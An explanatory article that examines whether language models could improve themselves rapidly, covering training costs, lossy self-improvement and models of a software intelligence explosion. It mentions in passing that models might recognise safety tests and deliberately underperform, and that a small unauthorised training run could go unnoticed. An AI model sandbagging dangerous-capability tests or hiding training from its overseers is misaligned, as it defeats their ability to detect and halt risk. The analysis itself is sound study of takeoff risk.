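# Can large language models improve themselves quickly? The cost of retraining and the effect of laboratory caution

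## How language models are trained and what self-improvement would mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes a lasting improvement to itself that makes the next improvement easier or faster. The idea dates from the 1960s. Today people mostly discuss it in connection with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the companies that build these models now use them to help build the next ones. In its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this trend, taken far enough, leads to a system that can develop its own successor without human help. A common objection is that a language model's abilities are stored in numbers that only long and costly training can set, so no such model could improve itself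 quickly. Judging this objection requires some knowledge of how training works and of the several things people mean by self-improvement.

### Tokens, weights and training

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations on numbers. Software cuts text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes (each about three quarters of an English word), and turns each token into numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. Whether the reply is fluent or gibberish depends on the weights, which are numbers that describe the connections inside the network. A large model can have billions or even trillions of weights, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025).

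A model's weights start out random, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and training adjusts them. In the long first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens. The training software feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and calculates for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then moves all the weights a little in the better direction and goes on to the next stretch. This method, called gradient descent, changes each weight *w* to *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*, where L measures the prediction error and η is a small step size that the engineers choose.

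Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about the later stages of training, describes a base model as continuing the user's text instead of answering it. If a user types a question, the model may well continue with more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper.

All training after that point is called post-training. One part is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples and changes some or all of its weights. Developers use it to teach a base model to follow instructions or to make it better in one field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general-purpose model trained further on radiological images. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training software adjusts the weights to make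 successful attempts more likely. People may judge success by choosing which of two answers they prefer, or a program may check whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. Automatic checking matters for self-improvement because it lets a model practise without a person marking its work.

Once a company releases a model, the weights normally stay fixed. A user who corrects a chatbot's mistake changes only the text of that conversation, and the next user gets the same model. A developer can change the scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model) at any time without training the model. The scaffold turns a model into an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once.

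### Why a model cannot edit its weights like source code

A programmer who wants to improve a program opens the source code, finds the part responsible for some behaviour and rewrites it. This works because people wrote the code in named pieces with known purposes. Language models involve readable code too. But that code, as *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, points out, is the machinery for adjusting the numbers and not the AI itself. (If Anyone Builds It is the website of a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers who oppose the rush to build superhuman AI.)

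An agent given access to the file that holds its own weights could open it, but it would find billions of unlabelled numbers. One weight can contribute to many unrelated behaviours, and each behaviour depends on a great many weights, so the agent could not rewrite a behaviour the way a programmer rewrites a line of code. Research in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a network, has helped explain how models represent certain concepts and carry out some simple tasks, but it is still far from explaining how a whole model works. Narrow edits, such as changing one stored fact, have worked in research, but broad gains in ability have come mostly from training. Finding out which way to adjust a weight generally requires running examples through the network and measuring the error.

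A model's weights are like a compiled program, which runs well but is hard to read. The source code corresponds to the training code, the network's architecture and the data. A capable model can read and edit all of these much as an engineer can, but the edits have no effect until a training run produces new weights. That run may be fairly small for a better fine-tuning method, but a better pretraining method requires retraining, which means training a new model from scratch.

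### Four things that people call self-improvement

Chen and colleagues complain that researchers use similar terms (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) for very different goals. It helps to sort the cases by what changes and how long the change lasts.

The mildest form of self-improvement is a better answer within one session. A model drafts something, criticises the draft and revises it, but its weights don't change, so any improvement is lost when the session ends. Chen and colleagues cite work by Snell and others in which using extra computation for revision and search while answering helped more than a larger model would have. They also cite Huang and others, who found that language models without outside feedback largely cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

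An agent can also make lasting changes to its scaffold or memory, such as saving a note about a mistake, storing a procedure that worked, or rewriting its own control code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental coding agent, modifies its own code, tests the modifications on programming benchmarks and keeps an archive of them. Changes like these accumulate, and people can inspect them, but they don't always help. On the SkillsBench benchmark, agents' pass rates rose by 16.2 percentage points when people wrote the stored procedures but did not measurably improve when language models wrote them.

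Developers can also change an existing model's weights by training it on its own output. In a method called STaR, the model writes many solutions to a set of problems, and software keeps those that reach the correct answer. The model is then fine-tuned on these solutions before the next round. In a later method, Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model also judges its own responses. Some researchers now update weights while a model is in use, even for a single query. All of these methods start from existing weights, so they avoid the cost of pretraining.

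Self-improvement can also mean that AI systems help build a successor model by writing code, running experiments or preparing data, and a company then trains it. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, in which the AI designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and says it has not reached that point. The word "self" fits loosely here, because the old model's weights do not change. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" is supposed to be. One answer that fits how AI companies work is a line of models together with the people, code and computers that produce them.

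### Which of them can be recursive

Improvement is recursive when a change lasts and makes the next change easier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it in nearly these terms and adds that greater AI involvement in research does not, on its own, show that such a process is under way. A higher benchmark score doesn't show it either. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) discusses a coding agent that revised its own control code and then did better on benchmarks. This was recursive only if the revision affected how the agent makes later revisions.

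Better answers within one session fail the test because the improvement doesn't last. A changed scaffold can pass if it helps the agent make further improvements to itself. An agent that writes a better debugging tool and uses it to repair its own control code meets this condition, but one that writes a better tool for booking flights probably doesn't. Changed weights can pass on the same condition, but this is easy to misjudge, because a model that has trained itself to do better at school mathematics has not necessarily become better at producing or judging training data. A successor model passes if it is better than its predecessor at AI research, so that the model after it arrives sooner or takes less work.

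Recursive self-improvement is hard to establish by experiment. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review about robots, sets a demanding standard. The learners must start from the same point and have equal resources, and the revised method of improvement must produce larger gains than the old one. Without equal resources, an experimenter could mistake the effect of a bigger budget for recursive self-improvement. AI companies' computing budgets have grown enormously, so a series of better models does not by itself show that the models are improving themselves.

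The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) defined the levels differently. He separated self-modification, which need not improve anything, from weak and strong recursive self-improvement. Weak systems tune their performance inside a fixed framework and meet diminishing returns, while strong ones improve their ability to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which adopts this scheme, judges that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level. That level is close to the two-part test, except that Yampolskiy's version includes the prospect of endless improvement. It seems better to leave that prospect out of the definition, because a recursive process can still slow down and stop.

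### From Good's argument to deep learning

The discussion began with a 1965 argument by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines, and Good concluded, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes, that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Good (1962) had already proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, then one at the level of "the baby Newton", teaching it how it was made and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine.

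In both versions the machine designs another machine, so Good's account is closest to the successor model. Good does not specify in his core argument how long each generation takes or what it costs, and much of the later disagreement is about these two questions.

The idea of a program that edits itself comes more from Yudkowsky (2002), whose *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* described a "seed AI" that its programmers design from the start to understand and modify itself. At first it could improve only small parts of itself, against performance measures that the programmers supplied. As its understanding grew, it would take on larger parts, until it could invent a new process that added to its intelligence and fit that process into the rest. Yudkowsky contrasted this with human culture, in which knowledge makes further knowledge easier to gain but the brains that do the work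 have stayed much the same. A seed AI would improve the system that makes the improvements.

Yudkowsky did not treat a runaway as automatic, and he expected human programmers to do most of the work early on. He compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder, where progress depends on whether each rung brings enough new opportunities into view to reach the next. If each improvement opens the way to further improvements worth half as much, the total gain is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2, so the system ends with about double the original gain. If each improvement instead opens the way to others worth at least as much as itself, the total has no limit. Even then, the arithmetic leaves out time, since a thousand steps add up to the same total whether each takes an hour or three months.

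Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made many people doubt the seed AI picture, in which an AI has parts with known purposes and can change one of them in place. A language model's abilities are spread across weights that nobody designed, and improving them substantially usually takes a training run. Sceptics concluded that any feedback loop would have to go through successor models, each requiring money, computing power and months of work, and that an intelligence explosion over days or weeks had become much less plausible.

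This is a strong objection to seed AI as Yudkowsky described it in 2002, but a weaker one to Good's argument, which requires only machines that design better machines. A language model can also still edit training code and scaffolds, which are ordinary text. The objection is therefore mainly about speed. How much retraining slows self-improvement depends on what it costs and how often an improvement requires it.

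Caution at AI companies could also slow self-improvement. Anthropic warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, and several AI companies have written safety policies that call for added safeguards, or a halt, if AI speeds up AI research too much. If runaway self-improvement has not yet happened in language models, the cost of training and the companies' restraint are two possible reasons.

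## The case that self-improvement is slow and expensive

In the most extreme picture of an intelligence explosion, an AI goes through many generations of improvement in less than a day. Writers on AI risk often call this "foom". Some of them came to doubt it once language models became the leading kind of AI, and their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Real progress requires a new model trained from scratch.
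2. Such a run takes months, with huge amounts of data and computing power.
3. A run of that size is hard to hide from the people who own the chips and pay for the electricity.
4. The length of a training run therefore limits how fast self-improvement can go.

The argument holds only to the extent that progress requires training from scratch. Its more careful supporters conclude that a cycle of improvement might take weeks instead of minutes, which is a much weaker claim than that it can't happen. They also doubt that a capable enough model could skip training by editing its own weights, since learning how would probably take many expensive experiments. Some add that evolution never shortened the years a human brain needs to develop. That comparison seems weak, because people can copy a trained model's weights in minutes, while every child's brain has to develop from the beginning.

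### What a training run costs

The usual rule of thumb for the amount of computation in a training run is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) that the network uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from simple counting. As a token passes through the network, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find how each weight affected the error takes about twice as much again, or four more. The formula leaves out some of the work, especially on very long texts, but it is good enough for comparing runs.

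DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published enough about its V3 model to work an example. V3 has 671 billion weights, but the network sends each token through only some of its parts, so it uses 37 billion weights per token. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

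The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) lead to a similar figure of 2.9 × 10²⁴.

Dividing the number of operations by the speed the chips actually reach gives the chip time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the peak speed of the H800, the Nvidia chip that DeepSeek used, at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of that peak. At 35%, V3 would need about 2.6 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.664 million that DeepSeek reported. (A GPU is the type of chip that most companies use for training, and a GPU-hour is one such chip working for an hour.) The match is partly luck, because DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic at a lower precision, which the chip handles faster, but the rule of thumb clearly gives roughly the right answer.

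A fine-tuning run on the same model might use 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words. The formula gives 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1.5 million times fewer than pretraining. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens, and at that rate the fine-tuning run would take 1.8 GPU-hours and cost less than four dollars. Loading such a large model onto enough chips would probably be more work than the training itself. The argument from training costs is strong for pretraining but has almost no force for a fine-tuning run this small, even though both change the model's weights.

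### DeepSeek's published bills

DeepSeek is also one of the few companies to have published the cost of each stage of training. The figures below come from the V3 report and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the company turned the V3 base model into a "reasoning" model that works through problems at length before it answers. The first version, R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning.

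| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero training | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Pretraining V3 took just under two months on 2,048 GPUs, and its post-training used less than 0.2% of its total computing. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs and R1 took about 80 more, less than twelve days in total. The whole R1 project used about 5% as much computing as V3, but it could use so little only because V3 already existed.

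DeepSeek calculated the V3 total of $5.576 million from an assumed GPU rental price and left out the cost of earlier research and of trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total is therefore not the full cost of developing a leading model, though people have often quoted it that way. The R1 figures also leave out preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

A second well-documented case gives similar numbers. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of its open model with 32 billion weights at $2.75 million, also at $2 per GPU-hour. That is about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or eight weeks on 1,024 GPUs, of which post-training took about nine days. The paper argues that elapsed time gives a better idea of what training involves than a single dollar figure. That is right for the question of speed, because a company can raise more money but still has to wait for the run to finish.

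### Budgets at the largest companies

DeepSeek's bill is small compared with those of the leading American companies. Epoch AI, the research institute that published Denain and Wu's analysis, estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As of July 2026, the largest run it knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 150 times as many as V3 used, and would cost about $800 million at DeepSeek's price per operation. Newer models may well have cost more, but companies rarely disclose how they divide up their computing.

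Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, a figure Epoch AI takes from the news site The Information. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly figure presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

Most research computing does not go into the final run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took up 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing, of which about $500 million went on final runs. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never released. The estimates have wide margins of error,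 and they measure spending rather than operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips stand idle between runs and jobs fail, so experiments take a smaller share of operations than of spending. But final runs took the smaller share of spending at all three companies, which differ a great deal in size and business.

So an AI system that designed its own successor would have to spend much more than the cost of the final training run, because it would also have to find out what was worth training. This supports the claim that self-improvement is expensive more than the claim that it is slow, since a company could run many small experiments at once if it had enough chips. Denain and Wu also point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies could repeat their results for a fraction of the original cost.

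### Why post-training has become dearer

In 2024, post-training accounted for a negligible share of the computing DeepSeek used to train V3. Since then, companies have put far more computing into reinforcement learning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, in which OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. OpenAI increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired that model. Developers turned instead to giving existing pretrained models large amounts of reinforcement learning.

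Reinforcement learning costs more than fine-tuning because the model has to produce its own training material. Fine-tuning uses existing examples, and the model learns something from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may have to write thousands of tokens before a checker can mark the attempt right or wrong. In one of DeepSeek's smaller experiments, a model with 32 billion weights wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, and each answer could run to 32,768 tokens. A single step could therefore involve almost 17 million tokens, more than the whole fine-tuning run in the example above. Chips also work less efficiently when a model is writing than when it is learning from existing text, and Denain and Wu allow for this in their estimates.

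Reinforcement learning also took far more computing time than fine-tuning in two small projects. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a model with 9 billion weights to do web research, using about 240 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and about 1,536 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning consisted of only 100 steps with 128 attempts each, or around seven minutes of GPU time per attempt. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained a similar research agent with 3 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and 750 of reinforcement learning.

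The evidence for commercial models is patchier. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes coding tools, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. If this is typical, post-training's share of training compute has risen from a fraction of a percent to more than half in about a year. Cursor may not be typical, though, because it started from a finished base model and so had good reason to put its own compute into post-training.

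Reinforcement learning also seems to be getting cheaper for a given result. Epoch AI cautions that there is little public data on how its costs grow, but thinks it has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. *DEEPRUBRIC*, a small example, cost about $1,700 in all, compared with more than $30,000 for an earlier agent called DR Tulu, mainly because more detailed marking criteria let the model learn in 140 steps instead of 1,900. A saving of that size in one narrow task doesn't prove much about frontier models, but it suggests that 2025 costs are a poor guide to what the same results will cost in 2027.

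### Costs that return with every round

A company pays for a single training run once, but self-improvement would require it to pay for a whole cycle of work repeatedly. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) divide this cycle into generating data, selecting the useful data, computing rewards, training and evaluation, and point out that each round repeats every stage in full. The cost of an expensive method at any stage therefore adds up with every round.

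Discarded attempts account for much of the waste. Methods such as STaR, in which a model trains on its own correct solutions, generate many attempts and keep few. A model that solves a problem half the time needs two attempts on average for each correct solution, while one that solves it one time in a hundred needs a hundred. The model therefore needs the most attempts on hard problems, which are also the ones it can learn the most from. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Brown and others on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, in which a model solved 15.9% of the bugs when given one attempt at each and 56% at least once when given 250. That is a gain of about five percentage points for each doubling of the number of attempts.

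Selecting the data can also take a lot of computing. Some methods run the model over every candidate example to judge how useful it would be, and Yang and colleagues report that these are almost never worthwhile once the computing budget includes the selection itself. Simpler methods, such as comparing the wording of examples, do better with the same total amount of computing.

Developers then have to test whether the new model is better than the old one. When a second language model marks every answer, evaluation can cost as much as generating the answers. The Olmo 3 developers found that evaluation took up a larger share of computing in post-training than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers. They also ran each stage of post-training several times, because the theory is too undeveloped to predict the right settings. To choose a learning rate (the step size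 in gradient descent) for fine-tuning, they tried four values side by side, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. This took nearly 37,000 GPU-hours, seven times as many as all of V3's post-training.

Safety testing adds more time. According to Yang and colleagues, the main safeguard against losing control of a self-improving system is to test models for dangerous abilities and halt the cycle if one crosses a set threshold. These tests are hard to speed up, and harder still if models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly. But a developer in a rush could skip them, so they slow self-improvement only as long as people insist on them.

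These costs matter more because, in experiments so far, each round of training has usually brought less improvement than the last. *Better, Faster* (2026) put a small model with 1.5 billion weights through five rounds of training on its own answers to medical exam questions. With STaR and a similar older method, accuracy rose at first and then fell, possibly because the model trained too much on problems it already found easy. The researchers' own method, which collects more of the hard problems, kept raising accuracy, but by less each time, and they concluded that this kind of training has an upper limit. Five rounds with one very small model can't establish a general limit, but there is also a theoretical argument for one. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Zenil that a language model training on its own output cannot improve without bound unless it keeps receiving information from outside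 or gains some ability that present models lack.

Yang and colleagues add that weak models benefit least from self-improvement, because they produce poor data and judge it badly. DeepSeek found that applying large-scale reinforcement learning directly to small models worked less well than training them on a stronger model's output. Developers who want self-improvement to work therefore have a reason to use a large model, which makes every attempt, evaluation and training step more expensive. Overall, each further unit of improvement costs more than the last, at least while the method stays the same. An AI that invents better methods could avoid this rising cost, but none of these experiments gave the model a chance to do that.

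### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, makes a broader case that depends less on the price of chips. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects, he accepts that models have become central to building their successors but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. In his view, recursive self-improvement rests on three assumptions: the loop is closed, so models can keep producing better models; it amplifies itself, so each model brings larger improvements than the last; and it loses no efficiency as it runs. He thinks friction undermines all three, and expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

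Lambert's first objection is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents already do well at lowering a single number, such as a model's prediction error on a test set. But people don't always find a model with lower error more useful, and a good researcher has to make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also recalls that people were excited during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better network designs, but it never changed how he worked. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because AutoML programs chose among options that people had laid out for them, while a language model can write new code. Lambert expects language models to do more than AutoML did.

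He then argues that extra agents bring diminishing returns. A company might have 10,000 AI workers in a data centre, but copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, and a few people have to direct them. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents. Some can make use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 good tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction *p* of a job can be shared among *n* workers and the rest can't, the job goes faster by a factor of

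S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

With *p* = 0.9, ten workers make the job about five times faster. 10,000 workers make it just under ten times faster, and no number of workers can make it ten times faster. In AI research, waiting for a long training run is an obvious candidate for the part that agents can't divide among themselves.

The law is sound, but its result depends on *p*, which Lambert doesn't estimate. The value of *p* also isn't fixed, because agents may learn to plan and supervise work that people now do. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling their use of coding agents, valued at list prices, roughly every month. They were evidently finding uses for far more agents than before, though spending on agents measures effort rather than results.

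Lambert's last source of friction is money and office politics. Agents today make local improvements that use less than $1 million of computing a day. A frontier model costs billions, and he finds it unlikely that executives would let AI systems spend such sums on their own. He calls this friction minor but permanent. It might not last if AI systems came to make better research investments than managers do, since competing companies would have a strong incentive to listen to them.

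Despite these doubts, Lambert expects AI to bring "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, and thinks it may soon be able to do most remote work.

### A day and a year

If each generation needs its own pretraining, training costs rule out many generations in a day. Pretraining a model like V3 in one hour would take about 2.7 million H800 chips running as efficiently as DeepSeek's did. Pretraining one on the scale of Grok 4 would take about 400 million. By Epoch AI's count, the supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs (Google's AI chips) with the combined computing power of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H800. Even with enough chips, a company couldn't divide the work among them without limit, because each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

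A generation does not always have to take months. DeepSeek trained V3 in two months on 2,048 chips. With ten times as many chips and no loss of efficiency, the same run would have taken less than six days. Frontier runs take a long time largely because companies choose to train the biggest model they can in the time they have. They could train a smaller model faster, and would if better methods made it good enough.

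The claim that real progress requires training a model from scratch is harder to defend, because post-training alone has produced large gains. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress at one of the leading companies came from post-training alone. DeepSeek's V3 solved 39.2% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for high-school students, and R1, built on the same base model, solved 79.8%. The reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that produced this gain took less than two weeks. Post-training may not keep producing gains like these from an old base model, and SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI has since returned to pretraining.

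The argument about secrecy is somewhat weaker now that budgets have grown so much. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic spends the price of V3's entire training in about an hour and a quarter. An unauthorised run of that size would still occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and a well-run company ought to notice it. A fine-tuning run of a few GPU-hours would be harder to notice. But an AI that helps to build its successor in the ordinary way has no need to hide, because the company wants the new model and pays for the training.

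Over a year, the length of a training run limits progress much less. If a company trains four generations of a model in twelve months, the total improvement is about twofold if each is 20% better than the last on some measure (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1), and 81-fold if each is three times better. The length of a run limits the number of generations, but the size of each gain depends on how good the new ideas are and how much is left to discover. OpenAI made enormous progress between GPT-1 and GPT-4 while training each model from scratch, although much of that progress came from using more chips, which is not self-improvement. To rule out large gains within a year, one has to argue, as Lambert does, that the improvement from each generation will stay small or shrink.

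## The case that retraining delays acceleration without stopping it

People who expect fast self-improvement mostly accept that training a frontier model takes months, but they doubt that it must always take that long. They also point out that a company can do a lot of research during a training run.

According to one early reply to the slow view, the difficulty of improving language models would delay rapid self-improvement only once. Suppose an AI becomes better than people at designing AI and gets enough chips to run experiments and train successors. It then has a reason to choose a successor that is easier to improve than itself. The first such successor might need a long and expensive training run, but later ones might not, so self-improvement could be rapid from then on.

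Nobody knows whether such a design exists. It would have to be as capable as a large language model but much cheaper to retrain, and the most capable systems so far have all needed very large training runs. Finding it could also take many big experiments. So the reply describes a possibility but gives little reason to think it likely. It does show that we can't determine from today's training costs what an AI better than any human researcher could do.

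Another early reply is that a model as good at research as a person, running on specialised chips, might do theoretical work tens or hundreds of times faster. At 40 times human speed, it could do ten years' worth of human theoretical work during a three-month training run, and at 100 times it could do 25 years' worth, without any change to its own weights. If that work made training ten times more efficient, the next run could be far shorter or could produce a far better model.

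The arithmetic is right, but AI research depends heavily on experiments. A faster thinker would still have had to wait for the test runs that the Olmo 3 developers used to choose a learning rate. Ten years of thought without new measurements would probably produce much less than ten years of ordinary research. Both replies also leave open how long retraining would delay acceleration.

### Five doublings become six

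*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, tries to estimate how much retraining would delay accelerating AI progress. The research organisation Forethought published it as rough work for feedback. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress accelerates because of better algorithms alone, while the stock of chips stays the same. The note assumes that AI systems have already taken over all of the research.

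In this analysis, software doubles when developers can get the same capabilities from half as much training computation. How quickly progress accelerates depends on N, the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, which lowers N, but new improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises it. Using a standard growth model from economics, Forethought estimates N at very roughly 5, though it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. If N is 5 and software at first doubles once a month, it will double twice a month after a 32-fold improvement and four times a month after a thousandfold one.

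That estimate assumes that a better algorithm takes effect immediately. With retraining, each cycle of progress consists of improving the software and then training a new model with it. To make the cycle twice as fast, a company has to halve the time each step takes. Five doublings of software efficiency halve the research time, and one more can halve the training time. A company would normally use that last gain to train a better model with the same amount of computation, but it could instead train an equally good model with half the computation, which should take half as long on the same chips.

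The pace of progress therefore doubles after every six doublings of software instead of every five, and only five of the six make the AI more capable.

The cost in time follows from a short calculation. If the pace doubles over N doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before. For N = 5 this factor is about 0.87. If the first doubling takes time T, an endless series of doublings takes

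T + T · 2^(−1/N) + T · 2^(−2/N) + … = T / (1 − 2^(−1/N)).

With N = 5 the sum comes to 7.7 times T, and with N = 6 to 9.2 times T, which is 19% more. Forethought rounds this to 20%. The same formula gives the delay for other values of N:

| N without retraining | Total time without retraining | Total time with retraining (N + 1) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 T | 3.4 T | 71% |
| 2 | 3.4 T | 4.8 T | 42% |
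| 5 | 7.7 T | 9.2 T | 19% |
| 10 | 14.9 T | 16.4 T | 10% |

Retraining adds about 1.4 T in every row, which lengthens a sudden acceleration proportionally much more than a gradual one. Retraining therefore makes the most difference in the scenarios feared by people who worry about a sudden takeoff.

### What the result takes for granted

The conclusion that retraining cannot stop the acceleration is partly built into the model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition that helps show why. Progress accelerates even without growth in outside inputs, such as people or chips, if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. Economists call the ratio of these two percentages an elasticity, so the condition is that the elasticity exceeds 1.

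In Forethought's model, the growth rate of software doubles each time software doubles N times. This gives an elasticity of 1 + 1/N, which is 1.2 when N is 5 and about 1.17 when N is 6. Adding 1 to N brings the elasticity closer to 1, but it stays above 1. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive does not include the length of a training run.

If progress would accelerate without retraining, it will still accelerate with it. But Cunningham and colleagues doubt that AI companies have reached the point where it would. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and calculate that for progress to accelerate, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. The gain is roughly 9%, estimated from what Anthropic's engineers report about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is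 probably too high, although the figure seems to be rising. Their findings don't contradict Forethought's estimate, which is for full automation, because they are describing companies where people still do much of the research. But if the feedback stayed too weak even after full automation, progress would slow down even without retraining, and retraining would slow it further.

### A simulation that begins with a 100-day run

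A spreadsheet model in the same Forethought note gives a much longer delay. The simulation begins on the day a company finishes training an AI that can do all of the company's AI research. Training took 100 days and 10²⁹ operations, about 200 times as many as Grok 4's. At that point, algorithms are doubling in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as when Davidson wrote the note, and the company uses the chips from the training run to make further progress.

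In the version without retraining, all of these chips do research and each better algorithm takes effect at once. In the version with retraining, half of them do research and the other half go on training the AI. The AI's productivity rises in step with its effective compute, which is the amount of training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Better algorithms increase the value of each new operation but do nothing for the 100 days of training that came before. After 60 days, a new operation is worth four times as much as one at the start, but the AI's total effective compute has risen only from 1 × 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹. It reaches 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 days and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200. (The note's text describes the last of these as a 100-fold increase, but the figures in its table make it 13-fold.)

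Forethought ran the model with several values of N and later repeated most of these simulations with a first training run of 30 days. Times are in months, measured until capabilities reach infinity.

| N | First software doubling | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
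| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | not reported |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

With N = 3, retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16 if the first training run took 100 days, and from 5 months to 10 if it took 30 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training a frontier model still takes three months when the explosion begins, but that finishing that quickly is much more plausible if companies have already cut their training runs to a month or less.

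Improvement becomes infinite in the mathematics because each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite period. In a real system, as Forethought says, some other limit would end the process sooner. Stopping short of infinity shortens the process less than it might seem, because the early doublings take up most of the time. In the simple formula with N = 5, a 32-fold improvement takes half of the total time, a thousandfold one takes three quarters and a millionfold one takes 94%. An explosion that ran out of possible improvements after a thousandfold gain would therefore still take months.

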